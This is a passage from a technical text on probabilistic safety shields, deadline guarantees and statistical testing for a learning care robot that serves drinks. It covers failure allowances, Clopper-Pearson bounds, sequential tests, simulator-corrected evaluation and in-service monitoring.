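In the arcade game Pac-Man, the same kind of shield raised the share of wins from 4% to 84% with one ghost in a small maze. With four ghosts in a large maze, the player never won, with or without the shield. The shield looked only ten steps ahead, too few to prevent the ghosts from surrounding the player. For the cup robot, ten control steps last one second. That may be enough to brake for a hand, but it is too short to check a deadline 300 steps away, so a deadline shield needs a coarser model in which each step is a whole attempt.

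The ratio also behaves oddly when the best action carries no risk. If m* is 0, the shield blocks every action with any risk for every δ above 0. A robot that could avoid all collisions in the model by standing still would then have to stand still. Jansen and colleagues suggest lowering δ when the learner stops making progress, but here this has no effect until δ reaches 0 and the shield blocks nothing. A small fixed tolerance in addition to the ratio would avoid this.

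### A failure allowance for the whole episode

The other repair keeps the 5% as an allowance that the robot carries through the episode. Let b(s) be the failure probability that the robot may still incur from state s. It may take an action if it can assign an allowance b(s′) to each possible next state so that

Σ P(s′ | s, a) b(s′) ≤ b(s),

where b(s′) is at least the lowest failure probability achievable from s′. An offer needs no allowance, and a dropped cup needs 1, because failure is then certain.

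At the start, b is 0.05. A quick attempt needs an allowance of at least 0.1 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.075 = 0.115, so the shield blocks it. A careful attempt leads to an offer half the time, so the whole allowance can go to the half in which it fails, and the robot then continues with b = 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.10.

| Attempts left | Allowance | Needed for quick | Needed for careful | Permitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
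| 4 | 0.05 | 0.115 | 0.0375 | careful |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.130 | 0.075 | careful |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.160 | 0.150 | both |
| 1, after a quick attempt | 0.50 | 0.300 | 0.500 | both |
| 1, after a careful attempt | 0.40 | 0.300 | 0.500 | quick |

The allowance can grow after each failure because fewer episodes reach the later attempts. Only a quarter reach the third, so a failure probability of 0.20 at that point is 0.05 overall. Even the least reliable permitted choices, which are careful twice, then quick, then careful, succeed with probability exactly 0.95. A learner optimizing for short waits will be careful twice and then quick, which succeeds with probability 0.96.

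Ohlmann, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2025), in *Synthesis of Safety Specifications for Probabilistic Systems*, develop this idea for formulas that can nest probability operators. They extend each state with a promised success probability for every timed part of the formula. Each promised probability may be no higher than its average over the next states. They prove that a policy which satisfies this inequality at every step achieves at least the promised probabilities. Their algorithm finds such a policy whenever some policy would satisfy the formula with slightly higher thresholds.

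Their language has no operator with a time limit, but the cup deadline doesn't need one if the model's state includes the monitor's countdown. The per-episode requirement then becomes P≥0.95[G ¬violated]. The per-request requirement can't be expressed, because the language excludes "or" and therefore also "if … then".

Nested probabilities can change which policy is best. In one example by Ohlmann and colleagues, a robot should stay in states from which it can avoid danger with a probability of at least 7/12. The policy that avoids danger most often does so in three quarters of runs, but it stays in such states in only half of them. Another policy stays in such states in two thirds of runs. An engineer who wants few people to face a high risk of a late drink may therefore need a different policy from one who wants the fewest late drinks. So far, Ohlmann and colleagues have tried their algorithm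 only on two small grids with slippery floors, and it needs exact transition probabilities.

### When the probabilities are only roughly known

A robot that is still learning doesn't have exact probabilities. Aksaray and colleagues assume only that the engineer knows which outcomes of a move are possible and which of them has a probability of at least 1 − ε. Suppose the robot is d moves from its goal and has k steps left. An intended move brings it one closer, and a mishap takes it at most one further away. It therefore arrives in time if it has no more than (k − d)/2 mishaps, rounded down to a whole number, so its success probability is at least

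Σ k! / (i! (k − i)!) × εⁱ (1 − ε)ᵏ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to that number.

With ε = 0.1, a robot three moves from the goal with seven steps left can have two mishaps and still arrive in time, and the bound is 0.974. With five steps left, it can have only one, and the bound falls to 0.919. The algorithm blocks any action that could take this bound below the required probability. If it blocks every action, the robot takes the shortest route to the goal.

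This works for a drone that drifts off course and ends up one move further from its goal, but the bound doesn't allow for failures the robot can't recover from, such as dropping a cup. The guarantee also covers only the total time, so a drone that picks up its load after 25 steps instead of 20 still counts as successful if it makes up the delay later.

*Reinforcement Learning Under Probabilistic Spatio-Temporal Constraints with Time Windows* (Lin, Koochakzadeh and colleagues, 2023) removes both limitations. Its method takes a lower and an upper bound for each transition probability and runs the backward recursion with the worst outcomes given as much probability as the bounds permit. If the cup robot's designers know each probability in the quick-or-careful example to within 0.05, then in the worst case a quick attempt leads to an offer with probability 0.65 and to a dropped cup with probability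 0.15, and a careful attempt succeeds with probability 0.45. The highest success probability they can guarantee is then 0.942, which falls short of 0.95. If they know the probabilities to within 0.03, they can guarantee 0.951. Estimating the probabilities to within 0.03 at 95% confidence takes roughly 1,000 trials of each action, compared with about 400 for 0.05.

Lin and colleagues remove an action if any of its possible outcomes has a guaranteed success probability below the required one. If no action is left, the robot follows the most reliable policy until it succeeds or fails. The robot therefore always has an action to take, but the cup robot has no choice to make. Even with exact probabilities, a careful first attempt can fail and leave it with a success probability of 0.925, which is too low, so the method removes both actions at the start. The robot then follows the most reliable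 policy and meets the requirement, but it doesn't learn how to serve people faster.

To give the learner more freedom, a second version divides the task at intermediate deadlines and assigns each part its own threshold, so that the thresholds multiply to the required probability. The researchers tested it on a grid of 36 squares. A robot had to collect an item and deliver to two places before returning to base, with a time limit for each of the four stages, and it earned rewards for visiting certain squares on the way. Moves went wrong with a probability of 0.03, but the researchers also ran the method with looser bounds. With a required probability of 0.9, the results over a million learning episodes were:

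| Assumed upper bound on errors | Episodes that satisfied the formula | Average reward after learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 97.96% | 49.8 |
| 0.08 | 99.65% | 38.8 |
| 0.13 | 99.93% | 20.7 |

The version without intermediate deadlines earned a reward of only about 20 at each of these settings. Looser bounds make the robot more cautious than it needs to be, and here the loosest one reduced the reward by more than half.

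Intermediate deadlines suit a task with stages, like this one. They don't help the quick-or-careful robot, because however its four attempts are split into two parts, it can't meet any pair of thresholds that multiply to 0.95. Unlike the thresholds, the failure allowance can account for an early offer making the rest of the episode a certain success, so it seems the better starting point for the cup deadline, perhaps with Lin and colleagues' worst-case values in place of exact ones.

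### Why the robot can't simply stop

When a shield against collisions finds no acceptable action, it can usually stop the robot. Stopping guarantees that the robot misses a deadline, so a deadline shield should instead fall back on the most reliable action, as the shields of Jansen and Lin do.

Once the deadline has passed, every action has value 0, so the shield should switch to the next requirement, such as the looser 90-second deadline.

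A robot with both kinds of shield also needs an order of priority. If a hand is in the arm's path and only a fast swing would deliver the cup in time, the robot has to wait and deliver the drink late. In the simplest arrangement, the conditions that prevent injury rule out actions first, the deadline shield then rules out more, and the robot chooses among the rest according to the reward. If no safe action meets the deadline requirement, the robot sets that requirement aside. A weighted sum of penalties would be dangerous here, because the penalties for enough late drinks could outweigh the penalty for hitting the hand.

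Makarova and Abbas keep reward and constraint separate for a similar reason. They describe a care robot that could finish its morning tasks sooner by changing their order, although breakfast should normally follow the shower and the medication should follow breakfast. They argue that designing a single reward to balance speed against order is full of pitfalls.

The engineer has to calculate the deadline values with the injury conditions already in force. Suppose the robot may not make a quick attempt while a hand is on the counter. The most reliable policy needs a quick attempt only at the end, so a hand that stays there throughout lowers the success probability from 0.9625 to 0.9375. A deadline shield that ignores this rule will still compute 0.9625. The robot can still meet the requirement if a hand rules out the quick attempt in at most half of the episodes that reach the last attempt.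 If this happens more often, the designers need to change the gripper or the deadline rather than relax the rule about hands.

Stopping also doesn't always prevent injury. A robot holding a full cup of hot tea above somebody's lap would do better to draw its arm back before it stops. The injury conditions need their own fallback, which the engineers should check with the cup full, the cup empty and the person moving.

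### How far the model can be trusted

The main objection to all these methods is that a guarantee that holds in the model may not hold in the kitchen. Although 12 of 100 real handovers failed, nearly every course of action looked reliable in the first model of BERT 2, so a shield built on that model would probably have blocked almost nothing.

One reply is that a shield needs a much smaller model than the learner does, because it can leave out everything that doesn't affect the requirement. For Pac-Man, Jansen and colleagues left out which dots the player had eaten, which reduced the model from about 10⁵⁰ states to about 10¹². They learned how the ghosts behave by watching them in small mazes, and reused what they learned in larger ones. The cup robot's shield could likewise ignore the colour of the counter and the smoothness of the arm's movements. A smaller model has fewer probabilities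 to estimate, so each estimate can use more data. But somebody still has to decide what doesn't affect the requirement, and may decide wrongly, as BERT 2's modellers did when they left out a slipping grip.

Looking only a few steps ahead also limits the effect of small model errors, which add up over time. If a model underestimates the chance of a slip by 0.0002 per control step, the error is about 0.2 percentage points over ten steps, but 5.8 over 300, which is more than the whole failure allowance. A short lookahead works for collisions but is of little use for the deadline, because the shield can't judge from one second of movement whether the robot will meet it. Modelling whole attempts helps more, since the engineers can then measure how often an entire attempt fails instead of multiplying 75 tiny estimates.

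The strongest reply to doubts about the model is to give each probability a range, as Lin and colleagues do. If the true probabilities lie within their ranges, the guarantee holds even if nobody knows the exact values. Trials can support or refute the claim that the ranges are correct. But if engineers know nothing about the probabilities and set every range from 0 to 1, the guaranteed success probability is normally 0.

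Ranges don't help with outcomes that the model omits, because an omitted outcome has a probability of exactly 0. They can also miss dependence between attempts. Suppose again that the careful attempt succeeds half the time overall but never on a fifth of the cups. Trials of first attempts might give a range of 0.45 to 0.55. But after one failure, the robot is more likely to be facing a difficult cup, and its chance of success drops to 0.375, well below the range. The guarantee fails even though the engineers measured correctly. Neither Aksaray and colleagues nor Lin and colleagues describe a test in which the robot's real error rate was higher than the assumed one, so their experiments don't show how badly the guarantee fails in such cases.

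The objection therefore rules out claiming that a shield proves the 95% figure for the real robot, but it is a much weaker argument against using a shield. An unshielded learner also depends on assumptions, usually those of its simulator, and nothing stops it from trying actions that even a rough model shows to be bad. In the warehouse, the shield relied on a learned, imperfect model of the other fork-lifts, and successful episodes still became more than four times as common.

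The robot can also check the model while it works. In the quick-or-careful model, a careful attempt never drops a cup, so a single drop during one proves the model wrong. Other errors take more attempts to detect. If the model gives careful attempts a 50% chance of success and only 35 of the last 100 succeeded, chance is a poor explanation for the shortfall. When either check fails, the robot should stop exploring and use the most reliable policy it has while the engineers widen the ranges or add the missing outcome and recalculate the shield.

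## Testing the trained robot over many episodes

Testing the real robot, unlike model checking and shields, does not depend on a model of the robot and its surroundings. Engineers let the robot serve people, count the episodes in which it misses a deadline, and calculate how high its true miss rate could be. The calculation is short, but it usually needs more episodes than robotics teams run. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, give 10 to 60 trials per setting as the usual range.

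### The test procedure

1. Freeze the policy. The network, the shield and the control software stay the same until the test is over. If the robot samples its actions at random in service, it does so in the test too.
2. Fix the distribution of starting situations, μ, and let a computer draw each episode's situation from it, so that nobody can favour the easy ones.
3. Write down the pass rule: how many episodes to run, how many misses to allow, and which faults in the test equipment justify repeating an episode.
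4. Run the episodes. An episode in which the robot's software crashes counts as a miss.
5. Let the monitor judge every recording, using the testers' microphone and cameras as well as the robot's own sensors.
6. Report the number of episodes, the number of misses and the bound on the miss rate.

Without a rule for discarding episodes, a team can turn a failure into a pass after the fact. For example, if the test allows three misses and the robot has five, the team could discard two of them on the grounds that the volunteers were sitting awkwardly.

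*Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) describes a similar protocol by Kress-Gazit and colleagues, which also calls for someone other than the author of the success criteria to score the runs. Testers comparing several policies should alternate between them in one session without knowing which one is running. The protocol doesn't set a number of episodes, but Kress-Gazit and colleagues warn that many robotics papers may be "measuring statistical noise" because they report too few.

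### Why 59 episodes

Suppose the robot misses the deadline in exactly 5% of episodes. It then gets through one episode without a miss with probability 0.95, and through n independent episodes with probability 0.95ⁿ. The engineers want this probability to be at most 0.05, so that a robot this unreliable rarely passes by luck:

0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 = 58.4.

The robot therefore has to complete 59 episodes without a miss. A less reliable robot is even less likely to do so.

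The result holds at a confidence level of 95%, which means that a robot with a miss rate of 5% or more has at most a 5% chance of passing. This doesn't make a robot that passed 95% likely to be good, because if a supplier submits only bad robots, every robot that passes is bad. The confidence level is separate from the required success probability, which is also 0.95. Raising the confidence level to 99% takes 90 faultless episodes, while raising the required success probability to 0.99 takes 299.

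By the same formula, a collision threshold of 0.9999 requires 29,956 episodes without a collision, or about 1,000 hours of operation at two minutes per episode. Marzari and colleagues note that testing alone cannot rule out rare failures, and for collisions, even showing that they are rare takes a lot of testing.

The 59-episode test is cheap but rejects most good robots. A robot with a true success probability of 0.96 meets the requirement, yet it passes with probability 0.96⁵⁹, or 9%. The best quick-or-careful policy, at 0.9625, passes about 10% of the time. Longer tests can allow some misses at the same confidence level:

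| Episodes | Misses allowed | Chance that a 96% robot passes | A 98% robot | A 99% robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 9% | 30% | 55% |
| 93 | 1 | 11% | 44% | 76% |
| 124 | 2 | 12% | 55% | 87% |
| 153 | 3 | 14% | 63% | 93% |

The longer tests in the table only slightly raise the 96% robot's chance of passing, because its success probability is so close to the 0.95 threshold. It would need a test of roughly 2,700 episodes to pass four times out of five. Designers who want a shorter test should therefore aim for a success probability well above 0.95, such as 0.98 or 0.99.

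### The exact bound

After a test with k misses in n episodes, the upper bound on the miss rate is the value u for which k or fewer misses would have a probability of just 5%:

Σ n! / (i! (n − i)!) × uⁱ (1 − u)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summed from i = 0 to k.

If the true rate were above u, so few misses would be even less likely. The value u is called the Clopper-Pearson upper bound. With no misses, the sum has only one term, (1 − u)ⁿ, so u = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). After twenty episodes without a miss, the true miss rate could therefore still be as high as 13.9%.

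Three misses in 100 episodes give an upper bound of about 7.6% on the probability of a miss, so a score of 97% does not establish a success probability of at least 95%. The same score is enough if it comes from ten misses in 336 episodes. A report should give the number of misses and episodes, since the percentage alone doesn't show whether the robot passed.

These bounds are one-sided because the requirement limits only how often the robot may miss. Many programs report a two-sided interval, which splits the 5% error probability between an upper and a lower limit. Using the upper limit on the miss rate from such an interval raises the number of faultless episodes needed from 59 to 72. A two-sided interval can also show that a robot fails the requirement. For BERT 2's 88 successes in 100 handovers, the interval for the success rate runs from 80.0% to 93.6%, which rules out 95% if the handovers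 were independent. If the interval includes 95%, the test does not show whether the robot meets the requirement.

Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, recommend the Clopper-Pearson interval because it reaches its stated confidence level whatever the true probability is. They wrote about statistical model checking, which runs random episodes in a model instead of working through all its states, but the same statistics apply to a real robot. The textbook interval based on the normal distribution often falls short of its stated confidence. The problem is most obvious when there are no misses, because the interval then has zero width and a single timely episode would seem to prove that the robot never fails. Another common method, the Okamoto bound, is correct but needs far more episodes, 600 without a miss where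 Clopper-Pearson needs 59.

A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, a distribution of the testers' beliefs about the success probability before the test. *Memory Without Curation* (2026) uses a prior that treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. With that prior, 58 faultless episodes make it 95% probable that the success probability is at least 0.95, so the two approaches nearly agree in this case. The Bayesian result is a direct probability that the robot is good enough, but it depends on the prior, and a supplier and a buyer may have different priors.

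### Stopping early

A fixed test can end early once its result is certain. The 59-episode test ends at the first miss, so a robot that succeeds 90% of the time fails after about ten episodes on average. But testers may not extend a failed test until it passes. Suppose they allow no misses in 59 episodes and, if the robot fails, continue to 93 episodes with one miss allowed in total, then to 124 with two and 153 with three. Each rule alone would pass a robot that succeeds 95% of the time less than 5% of the time, but together they would pass it 10.6% of the time.

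A sequential test lets testers check the result after every episode. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test compares two hypotheses, such as success probabilities of 0.98 and 0.95. The evidence starts at 1. A timely episode multiplies it by 0.98/0.95, or about 1.03, and a miss multiplies it by 0.02/0.05 = 0.4. The robot passes if the evidence reaches 20 and fails if it drops to 0.2.

The limit of 20 gives 95% confidence. If the true success probability is 0.95, the average factor per episode is

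0.95 × (0.98/0.95) + 0.05 × 0.4 = 1,

so the evidence behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts with 1 and can't go into debt reaches 20 with a probability of at most 1/20, however long the game lasts.

A robot with no misses needs 97 episodes to pass this test, more than the 59-episode test requires, but a single miss no longer means failure. A robot that succeeds 98% of the time passes with a probability of about 86%, after about 190 episodes on average. A fixed test that passes this robot with nearly the same probability takes 260 episodes and allows seven misses, so the sequential test saves a little over a quarter of the episodes. It saves more on bad robots, since one that succeeds 90% of the time fails after about 30 episodes on average. The test doesn't guarantee any particular pass rate for robots that succeed between 95% and 98% of the time.

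Budde and colleagues point out that recalculating a Clopper-Pearson interval after each episode, and stopping once it is narrow enough, can produce wrong results more often than the confidence level allows. Of the ten tools they surveyed that can estimate probabilities sequentially, only two used a sound method by default.

Recent work in robotics mostly uses sequential tests to compare two policies. The test by Snyder, Hancock and colleagues needed up to 32% fewer trials than earlier sequential methods. In *Beyond Binary Success*, Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026) report needing up to 70% fewer trials than tests of fixed length. Their method can use partial credit, such as half a point for a grasp, and this often separates two policies sooner than counting successes does. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* cites a difference that took 80 trials to establish from successes alone and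 18 from a continuous score.

Partial credit helps designers choose between two versions of the cup robot, but it can't show that either one meets the requirement. A robot that always stops the cup just short of the person's reach might earn an average of 0.9 points without ever succeeding.

### When the episodes are not independent

The formulas assume that one episode's result doesn't affect the next episode's probability of success. Suppose a robot always succeeds in 90% of households and never in the other 10%, perhaps because their counters are too dark for its camera. Its overall success probability is 0.90, so it should fail the test. If all 59 episodes take place in one household, it has a 90% chance of passing. With ten episodes in each of six households, the chance is still 53%. It falls to 0.2% only if each episode takes place in a different household.

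The number of households and people therefore matters at least as much as the number of episodes. If testers can't use a new household for each episode, they should draw households at random and calculate the uncertainty from the differences between them. Resetting and rearranging the cups before every episode, as *Memory Without Curation* did with its scenes, removes some of the dependence between episodes, but not the part that comes from having the same volunteer speak in the same kitchen all day.

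Choosing episodes for their difficulty also invalidates the bound. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) estimates a policy's performance from 100 real trials by letting an algorithm choose which camera position, table height or object position to try next. This may well find the robot's weak spots faster than random trials would, but the chosen situations are not a random sample from μ, so testers can't put the raw count of misses into the Clopper-Pearson formula.

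### Testing one revision after another

Suppose the robot fails the test, and the engineers retrain it and test it again. If five successive versions all have a true success probability of 0.95, the chance that at least one of them completes 59 episodes without a failure is 22%. With 20 versions, it is 63%. The engineers will then release a version that passed by luck, even if they ran every test honestly.

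The simplest remedy is to divide the permitted 5% risk equally among the planned tests. With five tests, each is allowed 1%, so each needs 90 episodes without a failure. *AnyRank* (2026), which ranks several policies by sequential testing, is more flexible because it moves unused risk from one comparison to another.

The same problem arises when engineers test ten saved networks and keep the one with the lowest measured miss rate. That rate is probably low partly because of luck, so the final test needs new episodes. Engineers should not retrain on those episodes either, because the robot could then learn the test's particular arrangements.

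### A changed robot or household

A test result applies to the robot and the distribution of situations that the engineers tested. Gripper pads can wear smooth, a knock can shift the camera, and a faster processor can change the delay between an image and a movement. A software update can alter the policy's behaviour even if the network's weights stay the same. Engineers can decide in advance which changes require a new test, and these should include any change to the network, the gripper or the camera.

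Copies of the robot can also differ. If all the test episodes use one carefully calibrated prototype, the bound applies only to that prototype, not to the robots that leave the factory. The testers should therefore use several production robots, chosen at random.

A new household can also change μ, for example if more of its cups are hidden. The engineers can sometimes recalculate the weighted average for the new μ instead of running a new test. That requires enough test episodes with visible cups and enough with hidden ones, and it assumes that nothing else about the new household matters.

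### Adding simulated episodes

A computer can simulate 10,000 episodes overnight. If 300 of them contain a miss, the upper bound on the miss rate is about 3.3%. This bound applies only to the simulator, and simulating more episodes would tighten it without making the simulated grip more realistic.

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, use a small number of real trials to correct the simulator's error. The experimenters draw many situations at random and simulate all of them, then run a random selection of the same situations on the real robot. The estimate is

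average simulated result + average of (real result − simulated result) over the paired trials.

Suppose the cup robot succeeds in 96% of all simulations. In 100 situations that were also run on the real robot, it succeeds 97 times in simulation and 93 times in reality. The correction is −4 percentage points, so the estimated success rate on the real robot is 92%. The method then calculates a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in both the simulated success rate and the correction.

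Badithela and colleagues tested the method on a robot arm that picked up toy kitchen items and put them on a plate or in a box. They scored each attempt from 0 to 1, with partial credit for a grasp. For one policy, the simulated and real scores had a correlation of 0.72. Adding 700 simulations to 60 paired trials narrowed the 90% confidence interval from 18.7 to 16 percentage points and reduced the number of real trials needed by over 25%. For another policy, the correlation was 0.59 and the reduction was over 20%. When they left out that policy's most difficult starting position, the correlation dropped to about −0.05 and the simulations no longer helped.

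The saving is useful, but a 16-percentage-point interval is far too wide for a 95% requirement. The method is also harder to use when misses are rare. Suppose the cup robot misses 4% of deadlines both in reality and in simulation. The simulations then help only if the simulated robot misses in more than half of the episodes in which the real one does. The simulator therefore has to predict which episodes go wrong, not just how many, and that is very hard when the cause is a mug slipping because its handle is wet.

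Simulation is more useful for finding faults before the real test. Engineers can try thousands of arrangements, correct the faults they find, and then use the expensive real episodes to test a policy that has a good chance of passing.

### SafeManip: monitors for seven robot policies

In *SAFEMANIP*, Huang, Huynh and colleagues (2026) used monitors built from temporal formulas to test seven robot foundation-model policies, which are large pretrained networks that turn camera images and an instruction into movements. Each policy attempted 50 kitchen tasks in the RoboCasa365 simulator and 40 simpler tabletop tasks in the LIBERO simulator, with 50 attempts at each task.

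The formulas cover eight kinds of hazard, including collisions, unstable grasps, spills and contamination from raw food. One template for grasping is G(grasped → (stable U released)), which requires the robot to hold an object steadily until it lets go. Another requires a released object to settle. In all, Huang and colleagues wrote 20 detailed LTLf specifications and translated each into a monitor.

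Some templates needed changes before they worked on real recordings. Taken literally, the grasping template is violated if the episode ends while the robot is still holding the object correctly. The detailed version therefore uses the weaker "until" that Henzinger calls "unless". Huang and colleagues set a limit of 100 steps, or 5 seconds, for most conditions with "eventually", which gives these rules the same form as the cup robot's deadline.

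After a rule is violated, an ordinary monitor stays in the state "violated" for the rest of the episode. Huang and colleagues gave each rule a second formula that describes recovery. Once the robot has recovered, the monitor restarts, so it can count several violations in one episode.

Huang and colleagues divide the number of violations by the number of triggering events, such as grasps or releases. The cup robot's triggering event is a request, so episodes without a request don't lower its violation rate. Huang and colleagues also report coverage, the share of a task's expected rules that an episode triggers. Low coverage suggests that a policy looks safe because it did very little.

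However, a rate per triggering event isn't the success probability over episodes, and testers can't treat the events as independent trials. Eight grasps of the same slippery cup in one episode provide much less information than eight episodes with different cups.

| | RoboCasa365 | LIBERO |
|---|---|---|
| Policies compared | 5 | 7 |
| Episodes per policy | 2,500 | 2,000 |
| Episodes with at least one violation | 29–42% | 3–27% |
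| Correlation between task success and violations per triggering event | +0.66 (not significant) | −0.99 |

On LIBERO, policies that completed more tasks tended to break fewer rules per triggering event, but on RoboCasa365 they tended to break more. Huang and colleagues conclude that task success and safety over time are separate qualities, and that on complex tasks the most capable policies can be the least safe. The evidence for the second conclusion is weak. With only five policies, a correlation must be above about 0.88 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so a correlation of 0.66 could easily be chance.

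A second experiment is better evidence that task success and violation rates can diverge. Huang and colleagues compared three versions of one policy, GR00T N1.5, trained on different data. Task success ranged from 17.8% to 54.7%, but violations per triggering event stayed between 0.049 and 0.055. The more successful versions held and released objects more reliably but had more trouble getting them into the right container, and a single success rate would not have shown either change.

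Even successful episodes contained violations under every policy, although failed ones had 1.7 to 7 times as many per triggering event. The cup robot's tests therefore need a separate monitor and count for each requirement.

Huang and colleagues also checked the monitors on recordings of people steering the robots. A human reviewer watched all 81 cases the monitors had marked as violations and 19 they had marked as satisfied, and agreed with the monitors every time. This is good evidence against false alarms on those recordings, but weaker evidence against missed violations, because 19 correct verdicts leave an error rate of up to about 15% possible, even if the cases were chosen at random.

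Fifty episodes per task would be too few for the cup requirement. Even if the robot succeeded in all 50, its miss rate could still be as high as 5.8%, so the test wouldn't establish 95% success. Combining all 50 tasks gives a much narrower interval for the average, but the average can be high even if the robot performs badly on one task.

The monitors also use exact positions and contacts from the simulator, which aren't available in a real kitchen. Huang and colleagues leave replacing this data with sensor readings to future work, and they don't claim that the violation rates apply to other robots.

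### Monitoring in service

The monitor can keep checking every episode after the robot is installed in someone's home, but it then relies only on the robot's own sensors and can't count requests that the robot doesn't hear. The robot should also record how many requests it detects each day, so that engineers can investigate a sudden drop. A button could let the household report a late or forgotten drink. With the household's consent, people can also check a random sample of recordings.

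The records should show which version of the policy was running in each episode. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, describe a system that keeps this information through later training and testing. A new network must pass validation before release, and each robot checks its compatibility before switching to it. If the check fails, the robot keeps its current version. For the cup robot, validation should include testing the new network against the deadline formula.

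The engineers also need a rule for withdrawing a policy, and they should write it before the robot enters service. The overall miss rate changes too slowly to use for this. If a robot has missed 4% of deadlines in 10,000 episodes and then starts missing 10%, the overall rate doesn't reach 5% for another 2,000 episodes, which is 100 days at 20 drinks a day.

A cumulative sum chart, a standard method in factory quality control, reacts faster. It can use the same kind of evidence as the sequential test, but in the opposite direction. To detect a rise in the miss rate from 4% to 10%, the program multiplies a score by 0.10/0.04 = 2.5 after each miss and by 0.90/0.96, or about 0.94, after each timely episode. Whenever the score falls below 1, the program resets it to 1 so that a long good record can't hide a recent decline. With an alarm limit of 1,000, the chart detects the rise after about 190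 episodes on average, or nine to ten days. While the miss rate stays at 4%, false alarms are tens of thousands of episodes apart on average. A company with a thousand such robots would still get a false alarm every few days, so an engineer should look at the recordings before withdrawing the policy from the whole fleet.

The robot should stop serving immediately if it hits someone, or if its software fails to command a slower movement after detecting a hand. It should not resume until engineers have found the cause, because more people could be injured while statistical evidence is being collected.

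If the fault began with an update, the robot can return to the previous version that passed its test. If the gripper has worn out, the old version will probably fail too, and the robot has to stay out of service until somebody repairs it. Either way, the person needs a drink, so the care plan should name someone to bring it.
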